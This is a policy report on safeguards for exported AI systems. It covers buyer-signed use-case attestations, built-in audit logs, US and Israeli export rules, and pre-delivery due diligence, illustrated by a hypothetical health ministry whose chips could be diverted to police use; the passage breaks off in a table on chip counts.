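# Use-case attestations and embedded auditability as safeguards for exported AI systems

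## What is exported, and what the two safeguards add

A use-case attestation is a buyer's signed, legally binding statement of the permitted and excluded uses of an exported AI system. Embedded auditability means features built into chips, data centres, models or applications that let an outsider check how the system is used. Both safeguards address the risk that a system bought for one purpose can be used for another, often with no visible change to the equipment, and that the seller and its government may never find out. No government programme yet requires both safeguards under these names. Some of their parts are already in export law, engineers have tried others, and the rest are only proposals.

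In a hypothetical case, a health ministry buys a system that summarises patient records so that doctors can read one page instead of a thick file. The system runs on 1,000 AI chips in a state data centre that the interior ministry, which commands the police, also uses. Even if the health officials are sincere about the system's purpose, the interior ministry could use the chips for its own work at night, when hospitals need few summaries. It could instead use the summaries themselves, since a page that tells a doctor about a patient's addiction would also interest a detective.

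### The layers of an AI system

The health ministry is buying several goods at once. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *AI Consortia*, sorts them into five layers: hardware (chips, servers, data centres and their cooling); tools that collect and prepare data; AI models; security for all of these; and the finished application that a doctor or clerk uses. To track use, it helps to separate the chips from the building that houses them, and to count the data tools and security measures with whichever layer they serve.

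Buyers do not always take the whole set. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), reported an agreement that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that recent US government texts use for AI.)

The end use of an exported item, meaning what the buyer does with it, shows most clearly in an application, such as a program that summarises hospital files. A chip doesn't reveal its end use, because the same chip can run that program and also match faces from street cameras. US export controls on AI fall most heavily on chips, so officials often have to judge end use at the layer where it is hardest to see.

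### Three forms of delivery

How much a seller can see after the sale depends largely on who runs the machines.

In a hosted system, the seller runs the AI and the buyer uses it over a network. The seller knows which account sent each request, when, and how much computing it took. Unless the contract or the technology prevents it, the seller can also read the request, and it can close the account at once. The business-software company Salesforce offers foreign buyers a package like this, which runs on its own cloud architecture, according to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026).

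The machines can be outside the seller's country. IFP, a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department to favour American-operated cloud services, located in the buyer's country or elsewhere, for exports to countries that are not close allies. On security, it argued that a cloud provider can carry out know-your-customer checks (checks on a buyer's identity, owners and business), keep records of basic computing use, and revoke access. If a customer rents bare computing power and loads its own model, however, these records show how many chips are busy and for how long, but little about what the customer is using them for.

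Confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data during processing, further limits what a foreign supplier can see. IFP recommends it as one way to address buyers' fear of depending on such a supplier. But the protection that stops a foreign company from reading patient files also stops it from reading a police analyst's queries about those files.

A customer-operated system, such as the one the health ministry is buying, runs on machines under the buyer's control. Staff of the state data centre run the chips, issue the passwords and hold a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. By default the seller sees only what the buyer chooses to send, such as a fault report or an order for spare parts. The seller can refuse further help, but the installed system keeps working for as long as the staff can maintain it. IFP argues that in direct chip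 sales the seller gives up both visibility and control once the hardware crosses the border. That is a fair description when the equipment has no monitoring features, and embedded auditability is meant to reduce this loss.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who holds a copy can run it. The developer may be able to count downloads, but it does not learn who runs the model or for what purpose, and it cannot recall a copy. It can publish terms that forbid certain uses, though no identified buyer has signed them.

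A company that supplies an open-weight model, one with published weights, can demand a signed attestation from the buyer because the two have a contract. The American AI Exports Program, the US government's promotion scheme, allows such companies to take part. Its rules appear in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Models in the scheme must normally belong to a firm that is at least 51 per cent American, but a majority-American company can satisfy that rule for an open-weight model by providing the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support.

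Real deals mix these forms. The health ministry might own its chips, send difficult cases to a hosted model and translate foreign records with a free one. Each supplier would then see a different part of the use, and perhaps none would see enough to recognise a breach.

### A promise without a check, and a log without a standard

Suppose that the health ministry signs an attestation but the seller builds in no means of auditing use. The ministry promises to summarise only the records of patients under treatment, and to keep the police and the security services off the system. The seller can refuse to deliver without the signature, and can cancel support or sue if it discovers a breach, but the attestation gives it no way to discover one. Interior ministry staff could run their own jobs on the idle chips every night for years without the seller finding out. The signature also does little to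 distinguish honest buyers from dishonest ones, because a buyer who expects no inspection loses nothing by signing.

Now suppose that the seller builds in an excellent log but the ministry makes no specific promises about use. An inspector finds that an interior ministry account occupied 300 of the 1,000 chips between midnight and five. The inspector can't tell whether this was misuse or routine work such as payroll, because the two ministries share the data centre by design and nobody wrote down which machines each could use. Even if the inspector learns that the jobs matched faces from street cameras, the buyer can reply that it never agreed not to do this. The parties then have to argue about which uses are acceptable after the seller has delivered the equipment and been paid.

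An inspector can compare the log with the attestation, which makes it riskier to sign a false attestation. The log has to be kept at a layer where the misuse would show, though. A record of chip activity might expose the borrowed chips, but it would miss the borrowed summaries, because a summary takes the same computation whether a doctor or a detective reads it. The application would have to record who requested each summary to reveal the detective's use.

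### Licences, conditions and "knowledge"

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user. For example, the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Brazil or Indonesia.

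A licence condition is a term attached to that permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might let the exporter ship the 1,000 chips provided that they stay in the named data centre, or that the health ministry reports each year on who has used them. The state can enforce a licence condition, whereas a contract alone leaves enforcement to the seller, who may not want to lose a customer. *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the regulations, provides for administrative sanctions by BIS and criminal sanctions by a court.

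The regulations already contain something close to an attestation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a statement or certification made in connection with an export remains in effect, and whoever made it must notify BIS in writing of any change in a material fact or intention. If the health ministry certified a purely medical use and later decided to give the police access, it would have to report that decision. The rule relies on reports from people who may want to hide such changes, so an audit would add a check for changes that go unreported.

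A seller's own liability often depends on what it knew, and US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University, reproduces the definition. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", a phrase that has been in the definition since 1996. Regulators may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. For example, if a licence forbids police use of the health ministry's chips, a seller who strongly suspects that the police will get them and deliberately doesn't ask may count as having known.

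BIS has begun to apply this definition in full. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 between US authorities and an exporter of chip-design software over its sales to China. The company pleaded guilty in the criminal case. The BIS settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", which Carlson reads as an escalation from cases based on actual knowledge. He considers a $5.8 million settlement in August 2025 part of the same shift.

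Under this standard, an attestation gives the seller a documented reason to believe the use is lawful, but it offers little protection once other facts contradict it, and an audit log keeps producing facts that might. A company that receives logs and doesn't read them is arguably in a worse legal position than one that never had any. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against collecting them, although refusing a log that the equipment could easily provide may itself look like wilful avoidance. Sellers are unlikely to choose to collect more evidence unless a licence or a customer requires it.

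### The American AI Exports Program

The largest current attempt to organise such sales began on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14320* to promote worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The order required the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia of companies that together offer every layer of an AI system. According to the department's summary in the Federal Register, the proposals had to comply with US export controls and end-user policies.

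The call opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. It sought "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer a complete package and do not need a named buyer. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the department named 33 consortia under what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. These have only 19 lead companies between them, because several companies lead more than one consortium, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

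US officials present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a menu. The consortia may also receive diplomatic backing, faster review of licence applications and referrals for federal financing. Designation does not guarantee a licence, and each sale still needs any export permission it would otherwise require.

The April notice requires applicants to identify any items, destinations, end uses, end users or technical features that may trigger export controls or other national security controls, and to describe their compliance programme. Applicants who do not yet know the end user may submit preliminary information without it. The stated purpose is to make the later licence review more efficient. Commerce receives a seller's forecast of where controls might apply, and the buyer signs nothing. The notice uses the word "attestations" only for the lead company's statement of its own qualifications,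 such as its experience abroad and its American headquarters.

The notice does not require anyone to audit a system after designation or to report on how customers use it. It does require consortia to describe their privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards those measures meet. Such measures keep intruders out, but they would not stop an interior ministry official who got a password from the data centre's own staff. Any later check on use has to come from somewhere else, and it could come from the export licence conditions and end-user requirements that the notice applies to every resulting transaction.

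Commerce weighs end use and end users when it decides on a proposal, as part of an applicant's "national security posture", but it is hard to tell how much they count. Just Security's June 2026 critique, *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, points out that the call describes its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words and never defines the national interest they serve. The only example of a security concern in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* is about sellers, specifically people associated with a consortium member who are under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls.

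Just Security and IFP both want the government to make its support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. The April notice directly addresses only cybersecurity. It leaves the other two to each consortium's compliance programme, for which it sets no minimum. The administration's AI Action Plan, published alongside the executive order, went further. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, quotes the plan's aim of facilitating deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". An attestation or an audit requirement could fit under that wording, but the notice includes neither.

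Commerce set 30 November 2026 as the opening date for a second, "on-demand" route, for consortia that form around a specific foreign deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. The health ministry could buy by either route, but the choice affects what officials can know in advance. A pre-set consortium may have won its place with a healthcare application months before anyone at the ministry saw the menu, and without naming an end user. An on-demand consortium starts from the ministry's order, so before any chips ship it can tell Commerce who the buyer is, where the 1,000 chips will be installed and which other ministry uses the building.

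## Writing a use-case attestation

Before the chips ship, the seller can ask the health ministry to put its intentions in writing. US export law already has a form for this, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. (The ultimate consignee is whoever receives the goods abroad, and the purchaser may be someone else.) Under BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser Content Requirements*, the buyer must choose a standard use, such as factory equipment or resale, or describe another use in full, and disclose anything it does not know. The buyer must also promise a replacement statement if the facts or its intentions change, and acknowledge that a false statement may bring a fine, imprisonment or exclusion from US exports.

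BIS generally requires the form only when a licence application includes certain major military equipment for a country other than China, according to *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. BIS may demand one in other cases, so it could ask the health ministry to sign.

A ministry could complete the form honestly and still give an inspector very little to check. For example, "processing of health data" might be accepted as a description of use. The form does not require the buyer to state which hall will house the chips, who will have accounts or which uses are ruled out. The buyer also does not agree to an inspection by signing it.

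For computers that need a licence for China, BIS also requires a document that China's commerce ministry issues and seals. BIS's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* lists what the document must contain: the importer and exporter, the end user and end use, the goods with their quantity and value, and the importer's dated signature. The seal shows that the ministry vouches for the buyer, but the document has only one entry for end use and is valid only until the listed quantities have shipped.

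BIS drafted a far more specific certification for AI chips bound for China or Macau, reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the official rules, *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*. It covers chips below set performance limits, and the exporter completes it partly from information the buyer supplies. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and that no barred user will access them remotely. The exporter also gives BIS the consignee's KYC procedures, a description of the site's physical security, and a list of intended remote customers with links to any of eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS presumes denial if the exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export.

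That rule would not cover a health ministry in another country. Its entry for remote users is still worth copying, because someone elsewhere can use the 1,000 chips without moving them from where they are supposed to be.

### Who signs, and for which system

An attestation has to identify the buyer clearly enough for an outsider to look the buyer up. For high-risk sales, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that exporters collect the buyer's full legal name, registration number and address; its parent companies and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it); and the names of its directors and large shareholders. An inspector can compare each entry with a company registry or a sanctions list.

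The attestation needs to give ownership percentages, because several blacklisted companies can each hold a modest stake in the buyer. According to CustomsMobile, a US rule on affiliates, which BIS suspended for a year in November 2025, adds these stakes together. If one blacklisted company owns 30 per cent of a buyer and another owns 25 per cent, their combined 55 per cent exceeds the rule's 50 per cent threshold, and the exporter must name both in its licence application.

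A health ministry has no shareholders, so this buyer's clause should cover control. It should name the body that runs the data centre, the official who appoints its director, and the other ministries that use the building. An inspector can check these entries against decrees and staff lists. Leaving out the interior ministry would be a material omission even if every other entry were true.

Under the US rule, the person who signs must have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the buyer, and power to control how the buyer uses and disposes of the goods (eCFR). The signatory can't delegate signing to someone whose own post doesn't carry that authority. The health minister can bind the health ministry but may have no power over the staff who create accounts on the chips. The data centre's director has that power but can't make promises about how doctors use a summary. When the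 purchaser and the consignee are separate entities, each has to sign, and it makes sense to ask for both signatures here.

The attestation must also identify the system the promise covers. Serial numbers are enough for chips, while for software the seller can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Altering the file changes its hash. An inspector computes the hash of the installed model weights and compares it with the one in the attestation. A mismatch shows that someone has replaced or retrained the model, but not why.

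Ordinary updates change the hash too. Unless the clause lets the seller add each new version's hash to the list, the ministry will be in breach every time it installs a security fix. After a few such breaches, people will stop taking mismatches seriously.

### Place, computing power and access

The site clause gives the address, the hall and the racks, with a serial number for each chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. With that record, an inspector can detect chips that someone has moved, sold or swapped.

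US rules also require exporters to state the total computing power of a shipment. Exporters add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip, so 1,000 chips rated at 15,000 each come to 15 million. BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the number on the purchase order. The total can expose an oversized shipment or an unexplained upgrade, but not a change in what the chips are used for.

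A usage figure is more useful because it can help reveal undeclared use. Suppose the hospitals need 200,000 summaries on a working day and each takes one chip four minutes. That comes to about 13,300 chip-hours, out of the 24,000 that 1,000 chips can supply in a day. The ministry might therefore attest to a ceiling of 14,000 chip-hours a day. If interior ministry staff use 300 chips from midnight to five, they add 1,500 chip-hours, and the day's total of about 14,800 exceeds the ceiling.

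On a Sunday with half as many summaries, the same misuse would bring the total to only about 8,200 chip-hours, well under the limit. The misuse would still show in the average per summary, because 1,500 stolen chip-hours would raise the average from 4 chip-minutes to 4.9. To hide the theft, the ministry would have to report 122,500 summaries instead of 100,000, and an inspector could compare that number with the hospitals' own records. A usage clause should therefore contain both a ceiling on total computing and an expected amount per unit of work.

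The list of permitted users needs the same precision. "Authorised personnel" means whoever the buyer authorises, so the buyer could permit an interior ministry official by issuing a password. If the attestation instead says "doctors and nurses on the health ministry's staff register", an inspector can compare that register with the system's list of user accounts. The clause should also cover the data centre's administrators, since they can create accounts for others.

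Onward transfer is harder to define for AI than for ordinary goods. In the US statement, the buyer promises not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the items in ways that BIS has not approved. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *End User Certificate*, a sample form for encryption products, bars any transfer without the original manufacturer's written approval, which leaves the decision to a company. Both texts suit physical goods, which leave one place when they move to another. A buyer can copy model weights to a second building and keep the original, and a count of chips would not detect the transfer. BIS partly recognised this in its rules on chips for China. When a customer rents computing power on those chips, the exporter must verify that no undisclosed end user will receive weights trained on them without BIS approval.

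The health ministry's clause should cover the chips, the weights, the accounts and the summaries. The detective needs only the summaries, which are also the easiest item to forget.

### Changes, inspection, expiry and false statements

A buyer that signs the US form must send any replacement statement "promptly", which gives an inspector no fixed deadline to check. A better clause sets a deadline in days and lists the events that trigger it, such as a new category of user, a new data source, a reorganisation of ministries or a law that gives police access to medical records. It also requires the buyer to give notice before a planned change and wait for an answer, because a buyer allowed to report afterwards can run a forbidden project for weeks and still meet the deadline.

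The attestation must include consent to audit from the start, because a foreign inspector otherwise has no right to enter a state building. The clause specifies who may inspect, how many days' notice they must give, which records they may open and how they will protect patients' names. BIS has long asked end users of high-performance computers bound for certain countries to sign a related document, a security safeguard plan, which goes in with the licence application. It also requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres with validated end user (VEU) status, which means BIS has approved them in advance to receive controlled items.

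A use-case attestation also needs a renewal date, because staff, software and ministries change. US statements have time limits for a different reason, to keep stale paperwork out of licensing. An exporter must file the first licence application within one year of the signature and any later ones within four years, according to the eCFR. The chips will keep working after an attestation's renewal date, so the excluded uses and the ban on transfer should last as long as the equipment runs, or a buyer could wait for them to expire.

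Liability depends on when the statement became untrue. If the health minister had already promised the chips to the police when she signed, she made a false statement, and a dated memo or a budget line could prove it. If the police asked a year later and she agreed, the original statement was true, and the offence is the failure to report the change. The clause should cover both cases. The penalties on the US form are fines and prison, which are more likely to deter a company executive who travels than a serving minister. The threat of losing future US exports is more credible against a state, and the seller can add remedies by contract.

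### Three ways to set the scope

The clauses on use determine what counts as a breach, but international practice offers little guidance for drafting them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that years of discussion had produced no code specifying which military and security uses of AI deserve especially strict export controls. States have clear rules against exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also have "catch-all" controls, which can cover unlisted goods intended for such weapons or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These rules and controls don't clearly cover AI exported to a police force for matching faces from street cameras.

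Lists of controlled products do not fill the gap. Since 2012 the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, have added five categories of spyware and other cyber-surveillance tools to their lists, according to SIPRI (2025). Those tools are made for surveillance, but a general-purpose model can summarise a hospital file or rank a list of names by suspicion, so its end use is no easier to tell from the product than a chip's is. SIPRI wants states to announce which end uses of AI should trigger controls. Until they do, the buyer and seller have to agree on those uses themselves.

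A closed list of permitted uses makes every other use a breach. If an inspector finds a health ministry's model ranking names, they don't have to work out why, because ranking names is not on the list. But with a general-purpose model, the list also prohibits harmless uses. A nurse who asks for a translation of a discharge letter would breach the attestation if translation is not listed. A buyer who has to seek permission for every minor use will eventually stop asking or demand wider wording, and one broad phrase can permit the uses the list was meant to exclude. For example, "healthcare and public safety" would permit police use.

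A list of prohibited uses would allow the nurse's translation. Such a list works well where the parties can describe the danger exactly. For nuclear items, for example, the end user certifies that neither the goods nor copies of them will be used in any activity named in a particular section of the regulations. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the drafter has to foresee each misuse. A ban on face recognition would not stop the police from using the model to summarise informants' reports. The inspector also has to prove what a job was for, which is much harder than proving that it was not a patient summary.

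A general human-rights clause, such as a promise not to use the system to violate human rights, can cover abuses that nobody thought to list. It also draws on existing law. SIPRI notes that the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty gives states criteria for judging whether an arms transfer might contribute to grave human-rights violations. But an auditor can't identify a rights violation from a log alone. For example, whether surveillance of a suspect was lawful depends on the evidence against that person, the court's approval and the local law, and the buyer will have its own view of all three. The clause becomes usable if it names a body whose findings count, such as a regional human-rights court, and specifies what the seller may do if that body finds a violation. Even then, it works slowly and mostly after people have been harmed.

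For the health ministry, the attestation should rely mainly on the closed list. The system has one job, so the list can be short, and the ministry can add translation by giving notice. A few exclusions should override the list to settle the most foreseeable disputes in advance. The human-rights clause is then a fallback for disputes that the list and exclusions don't settle.

The effect of a contested word such as "terrorism" depends on whether the attestation uses it to name a forbidden purpose or a permitted one. In the Israeli encryption certificate, the buyer promises not to assist "criminal and / or terrorist activities", so a broad definition of terrorism restricts the buyer. If the buyer instead promises to use a tool only against terrorism, the same definition gives the buyer more freedom. A government that calls its opponents terrorists gives up little by signing the first promise,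 while the second would let it use the tool against them.

No agreed definition of terrorism prevents this. A UN human-rights expert's report, United Nations (2023), concluded that states define terrorism to advance their own interests, few of which concern human rights. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) recounts that Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, recommended an international definition in January 2026, and that the Human Rights Council discussed it that March. According to *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (ACHRS, 2026), the report holds that terrorism is distinctly wrong because it uses terror against the public as an instrument, or because it compels governments. A drafter could borrow that idea, but it remains a proposal.

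"Public safety" is an even looser term. It can cover an epidemic, a burst dam or a peaceful march, though a health ministry has legitimate reasons to want it. The drafter can ask what the ministry needs and write that instead, for example "weekly counts of infectious disease cases by district, without patients' names".

### Israel's declaration for buyers of cyber tools

Israel tried to define such words more precisely in December 2021. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had blacklisted NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to a target's phone. Then it emerged that someone had used NSO spyware against 11 US State Department employees in Uganda, according to *Fearing misuse, Israel tightens supervision of cyber exports* (Federman, 2021). Israel approves exports of such tools only to governments, according to the defence ministry statement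 in WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*. A government now had to sign a revised declaration before Israel would issue a licence.

The Israel Ministry of Defense's general form, *End Use / User Certificate* (2014), had a single entry for "Purpose of end use" beside promises of exclusive use and no transfer. Under the 2021 text, a buyer may use a cyber system only to investigate and prevent terrorist acts and serious crimes, and the text defines both. Forrester reported in *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports* that a serious crime is one that carries six years or more in prison under the buyer's own law. According to NDTV, the listed terrorist acts include attacking people and public facilities, seizing aircraft and releasing dangerous substances.

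The declaration also states that expressing an opinion or criticism, or presenting data about the state, does not "in and of itself" amount to a terrorist act or a serious crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry to tighten regulation on cyber exports* called this a major move, because many non-democratic governments treat even peaceful opposition as a crime. The buyer must also obtain the necessary legal approvals before using the system and not harm people "merely" because of their religion, ethnicity, political affiliation or similar traits.

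An inspector can easily test some of this by looking up the sentence for an offence in the buyer's criminal code and checking whether a judge approved an operation before it began. But the buyer writes that code, which weakens the six-year rule. If its parliament raises the penalty for "spreading false news" from three years to seven, the permitted use of the spyware widens without any change to the declaration. The speech exception would protect a journalist who only published, but it might not protect one who also organised a strike, since the government could say it was targeting the journalist for the strike and not for the opinion.

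Kogosowski (2021), in *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*, raised another possible loophole. The definition of terrorism includes "seriously destabilizing" a country's fundamental political, constitutional, economic or social structures, and she asked whether some governments might argue that public criticism does this. The speech exception covers the simplest case, criticism alone, but it gives an inspector no way to determine when criticism, a boycott and a mass protest together become serious destabilisation.

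There is little evidence on whether the new wording changed buyers' behaviour, and the timing makes its effect hard to judge. On 25 November, less than two weeks before the announcement, the ministry cut the list of eligible countries from 102 to 37, according to a Calcalist report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among the countries removed. Any later fall in abuse could be due more to that cut than to the declaration.

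Accounts of the penalty also differ. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a violator would immediately lose the use of the system. Federman quotes the ministry's own, milder wording, under which violators could face sanctions, "including limiting the cyber system and/or disconnecting it". Either penalty depends on somebody discovering the violation, for instance from the spyware's logs, and critics had long accused Israel of lax oversight of the industry.

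### The health ministry's attestation in two versions

A hurried official might draft the following for the health ministry:

> The Ministry of Health will use the AI system for healthcare and related public purposes, in accordance with national law and with respect for human rights. Only authorised personnel will have access. The Ministry will inform the seller of any significant change.

Most of the words an inspector would have to apply ("related", "authorised", "significant") mean whatever the ministry decides they mean. A testable version is longer:

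1. The Ministry of Health buys the system and the State Data Centre operates it. Both sign. The Ministry of the Interior also uses the building.
2. The system consists of 1,000 chips, the model and the application. Annex A lists the chips' serial numbers and the software's hashes. The seller adds the hash of each update it issues.
3. The signatories will use the system only to summarise the record of a patient in a public hospital or clinic, at the request of a clinician who is treating that patient.
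4. They will not use the system or its summaries for policing, criminal investigation, intelligence or immigration enforcement. This holds even if they describe the purpose as public safety or counter-terrorism, and it overrides clause 3.
5. The chips stay in Hall 2. Only clinicians on the health ministry's staff register and the administrators in Annex B hold accounts. No employee of the Ministry of the Interior holds one or receives a summary.
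6. Use stays below 14,000 chip-hours a day. The ministry explains any day on which the average exceeds 4.4 chip-minutes per summary.
7. The signatories will not pass chips, model weights, accounts or summaries to anyone else without the seller's written consent and any export approval that the law requires.
8. They give 30 days' notice of a planned change of use and wait for written agreement. They report a new law or court order that affects clauses 3 to 7 within five working days.
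9. An accredited auditor may inspect the hall, the account list and the usage records on two days' notice. The records show codes in place of patients' names.
10. The attestation lasts two years. Clauses 4, 7 and 9 continue for as long as the system runs.
11. Each signatory has personal knowledge of these facts and the power to enforce them, and accepts the penalties for a false statement or an unreported change.

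The versions give different results when something happens after delivery.

| Later event | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry staff run face matching on 300 chips at night | Arguable: policing may be a "related public purpose" | Breach of clauses 3, 4 and 5; the usage figures in clause 6 give a warning |
| A detective reads summaries with a doctor's password | Arguable: the doctor's account is authorised | Breach of clauses 4 and 5, but the records show only the doctor's account |
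| Staff copy the model weights to another ministry | No clause covers it | Breach of clause 7, though a count of chips would not reveal it |
| The health ministry retrains the model to predict which patients may become violent | Probably allowed as "healthcare" | Breach of clause 3; the hash no longer matches |
| A clinic uses the model to translate discharge letters | Allowed | Breach of clause 3 until the ministry gives notice and the seller agrees |
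| Parliament lets the police demand medical summaries | Allowed, because national law permits it | Clause 4 forbids the use; clause 8 requires a report within five working days |

The detective's misuse is the hardest to detect. The testable version makes his conduct a clear breach, but an inspector would need some further sign of it, such as queries from a doctor's account about patients the doctor has never treated. A closed list also rules out harmless uses, such as translating letters, but the seller can limit this problem by approving harmless additions within a day or two.

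The new law is the hardest event to handle, because a health ministry can't credibly promise to defy its own parliament. If the police arrive with a valid order, the data centre's director will probably obey it, regardless of clause 4. The seller could refuse to sell to any country where such a law is likely, but that would exclude many honest buyers. Or it could accept that the ministry may have to comply, and stop supplying updates and support when it receives the report due within five working days.

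## Checking the buyer and the declared use before delivery

When the health ministry signs its attestation, the seller has little evidence for most of it beyond the ministry's word. But the seller can check many of the clauses against evidence the ministry did not write, and it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. The seller collects documents, traces the buyer's owners, screens the names against government lists, and considers whether the declared use suits the buyer's business. It then tests whether the site has the power and cooling for the order, resolves any warning signs, and records its decision.

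BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is the closest thing to an official manual for AI chips. It lists eleven red flags and seven due-diligence actions. The guidance is advisory, but under the "high probability" standard for knowledge, a seller who ships despite an unexplained red flag takes a legal risk. BIS was mainly worried that chips would reach military-intelligence and weapons programmes in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A health ministry that lends its chips to its own country's police might raise few of the eleven red flags, so the seller has to add its own questions.

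### Documents, owners and lists

BIS suggests that sellers ask a new customer for a business licence, the addresses where the chips will be delivered and installed, and the location of its ultimate parent company's headquarters. The customer should also say whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. The seller then looks for contradictions, such as a telephone number that doesn't match the end user's country.

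A health ministry has no business licence, so the seller can ask for the decree that gives the ministry its place in the data centre and look for the purchase in the state budget. The budget is useful evidence because officials wrote it for parliament, not for the seller. If it shows that the money comes from the interior ministry, the seller has found something that the attestation leaves out.

The ministry has no owners to trace either, but the data centre may rent spare capacity to private companies that do. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of one such tenant. The tenant's ultimate parent is in China, because the Chinese company controls the holding company and the holding company controls the tenant. Multiplying the two stakes can obscure this control, because it gives the Chinese company only 48 per cent of the tenant.

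The distinction matters under the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence for chips they know are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to 800 of the health ministry's chips, and the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The seller therefore needs a list of the other tenants, including those in other halls.

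BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on combined ownership stakes held by blacklisted parties on hold until 10 January 2027. A seller who finds such stakes before then should still ask more questions.

Next the seller searches government lists for every name. Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters search at least five US sources: the Entity List of foreign parties that face special licence requirements, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and BIS's lists of denied persons, unverified parties and military end users. BIS adds that an address identical or similar to a listed party's is a warning sign. In a building with several state tenants, for example, one could be a police unit on the Entity List, and the seller should then stop the sale until someone explains the shared address. But if the US government has never listed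 any part of the interior ministry, the search will find no matches, and the seller will learn nothing from it about who might use the chips at night.

Avellar and Grunewald propose making these checks stricter in high-risk cases, which BIS would define. The exporter's compliance staff or an accredited independent auditor would collect the documents, though the United States does not yet have a scheme for accrediting such auditors. Either could also do the screening, or leave it to approved software that searches company filings for hidden links. The exporter would then file a form with BIS confirming that it had searched the lists, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. The software depends on the quality of its data, so it may miss links hidden in a complicated chain of companies in a country with poor public records.

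Another proposal is to audit the exporters' own checks. For each customer above a set number of chips, the exporter would upload a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find customers with no report, and BIS officers would read the high-risk ones. The comparison is necessary because an exporter might avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the threshold.

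Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits as medium in effectiveness, meaning they give real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around them. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, not test results. The researchers give no figure for how many bad buyers such checks would catch.

### The buyer's business and the size of the order

The declared use should also make sense for the buyer. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the customer first gives the exporter or cloud provider a declaration of its line of business, intended workloads and regions of use, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor then compares the declaration with company registries, annual reports and financial statements, and files a form recording whether they agree. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, might prompt further questions. The researchers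 would give this job to an auditor with local expertise because such records are hard to obtain in some countries, and customers can falsify records they supply themselves.

They rate this check as low in effectiveness, again on their own judgement. A moderately resourced buyer could defeat it alone, for instance by setting up a front company whose supposed business would justify the order. They also point out that some of the most worrying uses may not need an unusually large amount of computing power, so a dangerous order can look ordinary.

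The seller learns little from this check in the health ministry's case, because summarising patient records is plainly a health ministry's business. The size of the order is more useful. It is based on 200,000 summaries per working day at four chip-minutes each, and the seller can test both numbers.

200,000 summaries a day over 250 working days come to 50 million a year. In a country of ten million people, that is five per person, which the seller can compare with the health service's figures for visits and admissions. The figure of four minutes per summary is easier to check, because the seller can time the application on sample records. If a summary takes one minute, the ministry has asked for four times the computing it needs.

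The right number of chips also depends on when the requests arrive:

| Time in which the day's 200,000 summaries must be ready | Chips needed, with none to spare |
|---|---:|
| 24 hours | 556 |
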